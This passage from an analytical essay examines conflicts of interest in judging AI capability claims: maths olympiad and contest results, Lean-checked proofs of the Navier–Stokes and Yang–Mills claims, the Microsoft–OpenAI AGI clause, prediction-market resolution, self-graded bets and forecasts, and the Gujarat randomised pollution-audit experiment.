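Grading its own work also let OpenAI publish first. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited because the IMO's board asked laboratories to hold their results until independent experts had verified the official ones. Willison quotes him and a reply from OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said OpenAI had spoken to someone on the board before announcing. The two sides disagree about what the IMO asked for. But companies have a reason not to wait for an outside verdict, since a rival that announces first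 may get the headlines.

The matching scores don't show that OpenAI's panel was as strict as the coordinators. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that five of the six problems were easy to medium by the Olympiad's standards and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Systems of quite different ability would therefore all have scored about 35. Both companies' proofs are public, so new graders could still compare them directly by marking both sets under the official scheme, retyped in a common style and mixed with students' work.

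By the next Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026, companies were citing official judging as a selling point. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, and that Xiaohongshu said no language model had previously achieved one "under the IMO's official judging process". Students sat the exams on 15 and 16 July, and the event ended on 21 July (Australian Maths Trust, *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai*, 2026). AFP published its story two days after the event ended and expected other laboratories to follow. Companies still announced their own results when they chose, so an outsider couldn't tell a laboratory that had done badly from one that had not entered.

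The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence gives entrants a formal part in the judging. Under its 2026 rules for AI models, each organisation that enters may nominate one representative to the jury, subject to approval (IOAI, 2026). Jury members can hear results and propose decisions, but only the contest's scientific committee and board can make binding ones. Competitors on a jury have a reason to catch each other's tricks. They also share some interests, such as generous limits on computing power, and on those questions only the committee and board can overrule them.

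### Organisers with something to win

OpenAI sponsored the July 2025 finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest company, and entered a model against twelve of the best human contestants. They had ten hours to write a program for one difficult planning problem. AtCoder set the problem, and software calculated the scores and displayed them live. OpenAI's model came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, who scored about 9.5% more. AtCoder could have favored OpenAI by choosing a problem that suits machines, though there is no sign that it did. The scoring also did not account for how much computing power OpenAI used to produce its program.

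Google had even more control over the chess tournament that opened Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025. It owns Kaggle, a site for data science contests, and it chose the game, the eight language models and the software that connected them to the board. Two of the eight were its own Gemini models. OpenAI's o3 won, and the better Gemini model finished third. The rules of chess determine who wins a game, so the organiser's main discretion is over which games to stage. Google can privately find out which games suit Gemini before it announces the next tournament. Letting competitors choose some of the games could remove that advantage.

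The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs on donations, tests models on puzzles made of coloured grids. It verifies a score only if it has run the test itself on a semi-private set of puzzles. The set is only semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the developer's servers. Closed commercial models can't compete for the cash prize, because programs must run without internet access and winners must publish their code.

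In December 2024 the foundation tested an unreleased version of o3 and reported a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. At OpenAI's request, it agreed not to publish the cost of the second run. The version released to customers the following April scored about 53% at its medium setting. The drop resembles the one on FrontierMath. Having a neutral outsider run both tests didn't prevent it, because OpenAI still chose which version to submit and how much to spend.

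The foundation's founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also run Ndea, a laboratory trying to build general AI by a different route, so they stood to gain if language models looked limited. Yet Chollet publicly called o3's result an important breakthrough.

| Contest | Who set the rules | Who judged | Who paid | Could the entrant hide a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the 2025 IMO | The IMO set the problems; OpenAI ran the test | Three medallists OpenAI chose | OpenAI, for its own test | Yes |
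| DeepMind at the 2025 IMO | The IMO set the problems; DeepMind ran the test | IMO coordinators | Google, for its own test | Probably |
| AtCoder finals, 2025 | AtCoder | Scoring software | Sponsors, including OpenAI | No, once it had entered |
| Kaggle chess, 2025 | Google | The rules of chess, applied by software | Google | No, once games were public |
| ARC Prize test of o3, 2024 | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, with fixed answers | Donors, for the foundation | Perhaps, since o3 was unreleased |

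Organisers with nothing to sell can still misjudge a model, sometimes by marking it too harshly. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems from other physicists, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored nearly 90%. They then gave Astra the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its replies attributed the discrepancies to errors in the solutions, and most were correct, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. The account comes from Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

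The correction seems justified, and one of the physicists, Andreas Karch, admitted writing a faulty answer. But a review that covers only the answers marked wrong can only raise the score. A balanced review would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right. OpenAI also gives Karch an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free. The gift can't have influenced this problem, because the faulty answer counted against OpenAI's model, but contests should disclose such gifts because the people who write the problems often help settle disputes about them.

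### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the judge's job. Lean, the most widely used proof checker, is a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its answer doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or who paid for it, so a judge's stake in the result can't affect the verdict on whether the proof is valid.

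An author can still go wrong before the proof begins by adding an assumption, or axiom, that makes a hard theorem easy. A bug in the kernel is another risk. Anthropic reported that a proof of about 13 million lines relied on only three standard axioms and that two independent external checkers had checked it. Outsiders can repeat both checks without understanding the mathematics.

The definitions are harder to check. Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean file defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1. The proof is then trivial, since 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 2 + 4, and so on. Lean will accept it, because it is a valid proof of the theorem in the file. Readers will notice that the theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture only if they read the definition or test it. They could ask, for example, for a proof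 that 9 is not prime under the file's definition, which would be impossible to give.

A similar worry arose over the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the problem in 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Its model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version, and anyone can rerun the check. But Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that some readers of the Lean code worried that it established a weaker statement than the one OpenAI had first written.

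OpenAI's defence is that it proved statements C and D in the official description of the Millennium Prize problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that this was narrower than the announcement had suggested, and that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The official description is a useful safeguard because people with no stake in OpenAI wrote it long before the result. But it is written in ordinary mathematical language, and OpenAI's own model translated it into Lean. If a neutral body published Lean versions of famous problems in advance, people who later claimed a solution couldn't choose the wording.

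### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI arranged an outside check of its next big result. On 26 October 2026 it announced that its AI had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a precise mathematical object. Proving existence is half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand its new results. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chairs the physics group, whose other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

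OpenAI therefore started the process by choosing whom to ask. It admitted that this choice affects who gets involved first and gives some people information that others lack. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了* (2026), the shepherds' job was to understand and verify the proofs, explain them, check the credit given to earlier work and decide how to release the material. The committee published its own rules and procedures. Its statements of 3 and 25 November don't mention payment.

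The members had other things at stake, including the chance to read a historic result weeks before their colleagues. Douglas had already used Lean to check a basic result in the same field (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization of QFT*), so a success for this method would also be a success for his own research programme. That earlier result concerned axioms named partly after Jaffe. Pearl notes that OpenAI's shepherds are often scholars whose work its models build on. These scholars are the best placed to notice missing credit, but they also gain when someone restores it.

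The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Judges who wanted only to please OpenAI could have accepted its own test and kept quiet about credit. Still, these criticisms didn't overturn OpenAI's main claim, so the case doesn't show how the committee would have handled a failure.

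The biggest dispute was over secrecy. Douglas and colleagues explained on 3 November that the committee was withholding the proof while it checked whether the definitions matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. Two days later, under pressure from mathematicians, the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week but still planned to withhold a 1,147-page text, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. Lausson reported that the Lean proof came out on 10 November with a part missing. The committee released the rest of its material on 25 November.

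For two weeks, the public had OpenAI's claim but no proof to test it against. The committee imposed the delay, but OpenAI had already had the publicity. The committee's members defended a short, fixed hold as a way to publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes. They also conceded that a group shouldn't set the delay policy it applies, and promised not to delay any more releases until physicists had discussed the question openly. A hold would do less harm if it covered the announcement too, because the company would then have a reason to want the check finished quickly.

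### Whether a result is new, and whose it is

A correct proof can still support a false claim about what an AI system did. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. The site had listed the ten as open because Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post.

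Finding those papers was useful, and OpenAI's later models have solved many problems that really were open. The mistake was about novelty, which proof checkers don't test. People at OpenAI had read "open" on a website in the sense that flattered their model, and they could have avoided this by asking Bloom before posting. Bloom, an outsider, corrected them quickly because the list and the papers were public and he needed nothing from OpenAI.

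Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof has been much harder to settle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI says prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

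OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by which time some of those prompts would already have existed, so the timing alone doesn't settle this. A neutral reader would need to see the training data, the instructions OpenAI's staff gave the AI agents, and dated drafts from Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Both sides have a stake, since one of the two mathematicians works for OpenAI's main competitor, and nobody has the authority to make either side open its files. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but not where the idea came from.

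When OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an OpenAI advisory board, they declined and formed an independent group of nine, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members work unpaid, plan to publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). One member, Melanie Matchett Wood, said that AI systems' mathematical output often includes plagiarism and that usually no human will take responsibility for it. The group can recommend rules for credit, but it can't compel a company to follow them or hand over its records.

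Unpaid volunteers can't read everything, and in October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics, committed $15 million in funding and resources to mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, including $5 million from OpenAI. Two of the three funders are companies whose results the mathematicians will judge. Pooling the money makes a reviewer less dependent on either company, provided that neither can choose who reviews its own work. The mathematicians have a lot to review. OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts after three withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The withdrawals are about 0.4% of the original 722, but that rate is a poor guide to how many contain errors or missing credit until mathematicians have read most of the others.

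## Forecasts, bets and contracts: when the person who settles the question gains from the answer

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract whose terms depended on a capability claim that nobody knew how to test. Microsoft invested $1 billion and received a licence to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies, which excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

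OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, according to a passage from OpenAI's website quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity, and its independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. But OpenAI was still judging a claim that would take rights away from Microsoft, the other party to the contract.

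The definition also gave the board a lot of freedom. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could measure whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work before companies use it, or while laws or ethical worries slow its adoption.

### From a definition to a date

A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test protected Microsoft, which would lose access to later technology only once OpenAI's systems could generate those profits. It also made an early declaration hard to justify because, according to The Decoder's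 *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

In The Decoder's account of this test, systems must generate the returns, while the wording Willison quotes requires only that they be able to. The difference matters because an accountant can confirm that a company has earned $100 billion, but whether a system could earn it is a forecast, and the two companies had opposing interests in the answer. Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence, since a popular but narrow product could earn $100 billion and a company that gave AGI away might earn nothing.

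In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The panel could reject a premature declaration, but the published terms gave it no power to declare AGI itself if OpenAI stayed silent. A premature declaration was the more likely problem, since OpenAI had more to gain from declaring early. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose or pay them, so outsiders couldn't tell how independent the panel would be. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition and process remained the same, but they did not publish the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

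The panel's verdict would have had fewer consequences than a declaration of AGI under the 2019 contract. Microsoft now kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Fortune (2025) counted this among the significant concessions Microsoft had won from OpenAI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights still lasted only until AGI. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would stop, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if they had not already expired in 2030.

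Two months after the joint statement, the companies cut the link between AGI and the payments. The new terms, published by Microsoft (2026), continue OpenAI's payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

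### What an early or late verdict was worth

Before April 2026, OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. A verified declaration of AGI would therefore have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion in revenue. Microsoft would have lost that $2 billion, but because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, it would have recovered some $0.54 billion through the higher value of its shares. Its net loss would have been about $1.46 billion, ignoring tax, so it still had a financial interest in a late verdict, though a smaller one than if it had owned no part of OpenAI.

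Microsoft would also have gained from a declaration of AGI. Until OpenAI made one, the October 2025 terms limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. Microsoft still had more to gain from delay. GeekWire reports that a 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion.

Each company's chief executive publicly favored the standard that suited his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't much noticed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said he would rather look for 10% growth in the world economy. Both men may have believed what they said. OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the contract, so we can't tell whether the money at stake would have changed a verdict.

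Removing the trigger is a safeguard because OpenAI can now call a model AGI, or decline to, without changing what it owes Microsoft. A date and a sum of money have replaced the capability claim, and an accountant can check both. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion, which is 20% of $190 billion in revenue.

Reuters compares the old clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a disaster strikes. After a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, the market moved toward triggers such as wind speed at a named place. Buyers of experimental drugs likewise tie later payments to whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. These triggers reduce disputes, but they can miss what the parties care about, as when a hurricane wrecks a city but the wind speed at the named place stays below the limit.

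The companies also gave up the protection in the 2019 clause, which was meant to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. Microsoft will now have access to OpenAI's models through 2032, whatever those models can do. AGI may still matter in OpenAI's other contracts. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion fundraising could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If that condition stands, OpenAI still has a financial reason to declare AGI, now because of its deal with Amazon rather than Microsoft.

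### How a forecast question gets its answer

A forecasting site has to settle its questions, because people come to it to find out who was right. It can only make the answers harder to distort. A typical question has written criteria and names a source, such as a company's announcement or a public leaderboard. A resolver applies the criteria on the closing date, and users who disagree can usually appeal.

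Criteria written in advance work well when they cover the awkward cases. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano had first offered odds on whether an AI would solve the hardest problem. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the test, but he committed to a rule under which it was normally problem 6, with exceptions that depended on the subjects of problems 3 and 6.

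This precision mattered in 2025, when the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold threshold without solving problem 6. Yudkowsky's side was right about the medal, but the claim about the hardest problem would have failed. Someone free to choose the "hardest problem" afterwards could have picked one that the systems had solved.

Even detailed criteria can go out of date. One long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus is when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. One condition is that the AI must pass as human in conversation, in a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize. The Loebner contest ended around 2019 without ever awarding the silver prize. The resolver therefore has to judge whether some other test would have been good enough, which naming a specific prize was meant to avoid.

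Metaculus's staff and moderators resolve its questions. They can annul a badly written question, or declare the answer ambiguous if nobody can establish the facts. Forecasters argue their case in the comments, and Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution. Its staff have a reputation to protect but usually no money on the answer. The main risk is that they share an outlook with the forecasters they know best, though the public comments make a resolution biased in this way easier to challenge.

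On Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, the person who creates a market normally resolves it and may also bet on it. This lets anyone ask about an obscure AI skill without waiting for staff to approve the question, but the person who judges the answer may stand to gain from it. Other users can see the creator's trades, and moderators can overturn a bad resolution. Cheating openly drives away future traders, but a creator may still get away with resolving a close call in their own favor.

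Polymarket, where people bet real money, sends many of its disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond. If nobody objects within a short period, the answer stands. A persistent dispute goes to a vote weighted by how many tokens each holder has committed. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, while those in the minority can lose a small part of their tokens.

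This arrangement rewards voters for predicting the majority, which usually means telling the truth if they expect others to do the same. But voters may also have bet on the market. Suppose a large holder has committed $5 million in tokens and would lose 0.1% of them, or $5,000, by voting with the minority. If the same person has bet $200,000 on the wrong answer, the penalty is far too small to deter them, and their own votes may be enough to create the majority. They could still hold back if they expect traders to stop trusting the system and the token's price to fall.

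In March 2025 a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Token holders settled it as "yes" although the countries had signed no deal. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds. The same procedure can decide disputed questions about AI, and voters have far more room for interpretation when deciding whether a company has achieved AGI than whether two governments have signed a deal.

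### Leaderboards as referees, and traders who already know

Many AI markets avoid a vote by settling on a number that someone else publishes. Polymarket has regularly asked which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month, and has settled the question by the top score on Arena's text leaderboard. Nobody has to decide what "best" means, but the result is subject to Arena's weaknesses, including its freedom to decide how often each model appears.

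The choice of scoring method can determine who gets paid in a bet on AI models. Arena publishes scores with and without "style control", a statistical correction for the advantage that long or heavily formatted answers have with voters. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model led the corrected ranking, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the uncorrected one. Polymarket's rules specified the uncorrected score, so bets on Google won. Someone who bet on OpenAI after looking at the corrected ranking lost money, even though they had read that ranking correctly.

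Markets like this also give new people a stake in the leaderboard. Arena's staff could learn a score before traders do, and a developer's employees could know that a stronger model is about to appear. A bettor could also try to vote for one company's answers, and the larger the market, the more there is to gain from such interference. Arena's organisers never agreed to settle bets.

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which cites a report by Wired. OpenAI did not disclose the trades. Separately, the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets. Those signs justify an investigation, but a confident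 outsider with a new account could produce them too.

In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Fortune (2026). This is the clearest legal case so far, although it doesn't involve an AI capability claim. It shows that prosecutors will apply insider-trading rules to prediction markets.

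A prediction market can settle correctly even when insiders trade on it. If an employee knows that a model will launch on Tuesday and bets on Tuesday, the traders who took the other side lose money, but the market still settles correctly, and its price may become more accurate beforehand. The verdict is at risk when employees can also influence the answer. An engineer who has bet against a launch this month could delay it by finding another bug to fix, and a manager who has bet on a benchmark score could approve a more expensive run. A ban on trading by employees therefore protects the accuracy of the answer as well as the other traders, but companies can enforce it only partly because employees can trade through friends or anonymous wallets.

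### Two bets in which a bettor was the judge

Small bets between individuals rarely have an outside judge. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan tested ChatGPT on one of his midterm exams and gave it a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his exams by early 2029. Caplan wrote the exams and did the grading. His reputation was also at stake, because he had never lost a public bet.

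Two months later Caplan gave the same exam to GPT-4, the next model, and graded it an A. He wrote that the result had surprised him and that AI's enthusiasts had been right this time. One exam didn't settle the bet, but it made him much more likely to lose. He knew he was grading an AI's answers, so any wish to win could have affected his marks, a possibility that blind marking would have removed.

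The A he gave is stronger evidence than a low grade would have been. Suppose a reluctant grader gives an A to 60% of the sets of AI answers that deserve one and to 2% of those that don't. A deserving set is then 30 times as likely to get an A as an undeserving one. An undeserving set is only about two and a half times as likely to get a lower grade as a deserving one, because the grader also gives lower grades to 40% of the deserving sets. Readers can therefore trust a verdict that goes against the judge's interest more than one that serves it, provided they have identified the interest correctly.

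The first verdict on a bet made by the writer Scott Alexander was in his own favor. In June 2022 he bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to combine the elements of a scene correctly. They agreed on five descriptions, including a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if an AI got at least three of the five right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

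After only three months, Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He counted three scenes as correct. Imagen's operators had not allowed it to show people, so the pictures had robots instead, and someone had to decide whether a robot counted as a farmer. Vitor and many readers disagreed with Alexander's judgment. He withdrew the claim and acknowledged that he had declared victory too soon. In July 2025 he claimed victory again, with much better pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

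Alexander was eventually right about the technology, but that doesn't make his first verdict correct, because the bet was about what a system could do by a certain date. In September 2022 he had a reason to judge unclear pictures generously. The ten attempts per description made this easier, because he needed only one acceptable picture for each.

These cases suggest some conditions under which judges rule against themselves. Both men had published the evidence, and both had an opponent and many readers who could check it. The money was trivial compared with what each would have lost by looking dishonest. Alexander changed his mind only after the criticism, while Caplan reached his verdict alone. A developer that grades a secret test has no comparable audience and much more money at stake, so these cases are a poor guide to how it would behave. Famous examples also overstate how often people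 rule against themselves, because a bettor who quietly gives himself the benefit of the doubt doesn't become known for it.

### Forecasters who mark their own predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published one of the best-known self-assessments in technology forecasting. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, for a total of 86%. He expected those 12 to come true a year or two late.

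Some of his other verdicts depended on generous readings. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he defended this by pointing out that people carried computers in their pockets and on their belts. Few readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded in clothing" to mean a phone in a pocket.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong later had volunteers assess the predictions for 2009, and they rated roughly half of them true or weakly true. Armstrong's list divided the predictions somewhat differently from Kurzweil's, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers rated more than half of those plainly false.

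The gap doesn't prove that Kurzweil was biased, since he knew what he had meant and the volunteers had only his words. But readers also had only his words, so the volunteers' reading is the better test of how they would have understood the forecast. Forecasters who want to be judged by what they meant can write it down beforehand.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, faced a similar problem with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. It concluded that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the forecast pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on track. The first conclusion is more credible because it went against the group. The second was more favorable and concerned the predictions that are hardest to check, so the group may have graded itself slightly generously, though the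 conclusion could also be correct.

Even the measurable predictions could be graded in more than one way. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and in August Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%. One way to measure progress against the forecast is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain, which requires a starting score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when the scenario came out, had scored 62.3% with a simple scaffold and 70.3% with a more elaborate one. Progress ran at 54% of the forecast pace if measured from the lower score, but only 29% if measured from the higher one. The lower score gives the fairer comparison, because Opus 4.1 also used a simple scaffold, but a critic and a supporter could each find a reason for the number they preferred.

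Probability forecasts allow a more mechanical score. The forecaster can't adjust the result of the formula, but somebody still has to decide whether the event happened. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. If that outcome is disputed, resolving it in the forecaster's favor lowers the average over 20 questions by 0.04, which is a fifth of the total for someone with an average of 0.20.

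A forecaster can also gain from admitting a mistake. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, including his own prediction that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. Todd deserves credit for including such a large miss. But he was already more bullish than most forecasters, and his error supports the article's conclusion that people expected too little, so it was less damaging to admit than an overestimate would have been.

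That miss was so large that its direction is hardly in doubt, whoever does the scoring. Todd had more discretion over which forecasts to include and how to compare groups that had answered different questions. He found that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had missed by more than AI experts, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who didn't know the outcomes could choose the forecasts from a dated list, and a second person could resolve them without knowing who had made each one. If they got the same ranking of groups, Todd's own views probably wouldn't explain it.

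## Auditing and credit rating: what experiments and rule changes found

Nobody has randomly assigned evaluators to AI developers, so existing AI evaluations can't show how verdicts would change if developers stopped choosing and paying their evaluators. Four economists ran such an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The old audit system in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private firm to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

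*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how little these rules achieved. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable.

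In the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, 473 plants needed these private audits. Working with the regulator, the economists randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the economists chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of what the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

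In the second year the economists also paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The economists measured accuracy by averaging the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks. Readings that were too high offset those that were too low, so the formula penalised a consistent slant more than random error.

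### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The economists could then compare the two systems.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

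If the back-checks were right, at least a third of the passing verdicts under the old rules were false, compared with about one in twelve under the new ones. The new rules removed about 80% of the false passes.

The false readings clustered just below the pollution limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

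Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. When the economists compared these firms' readings with back-checks, the estimated improvement was similar in size to the overall one but less certain (p = 0.12), because fewer readings had a matching back-check.

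These findings support the view that biased judges misreport knowingly rather than deceive themselves. An auditor who sincerely misreads unclear evidence still collects it, but many of these firms charged less than it would cost to collect. The experiment is therefore less informative about judges who believe they are being fair.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

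The size of the average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the economists capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. For readings more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off a plant's power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, under 10% were. More accurate audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave plants just over the limit.

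### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got all four parts of the package, so the comparison measures only their combined effect. Testing every combination of the parts would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and groups that small would not have given useful estimates.

Even with more plants, there might be no single answer to which part caused the improvement. Suppose random assignment alone prevented 3 false passes in every 100 readings, back-checks alone prevented 3, and the two together prevented 15. Nine of those 15 would then be prevented only when both were used, so they could not be credited to either one.

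Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets, unless the auditor fears a back-check. Even an auditor who fears a back-check may be lenient if plants do the hiring and want leniency. A fixed fee that doesn't cover the cost of sampling encourages auditors to invent readings, however they are chosen.

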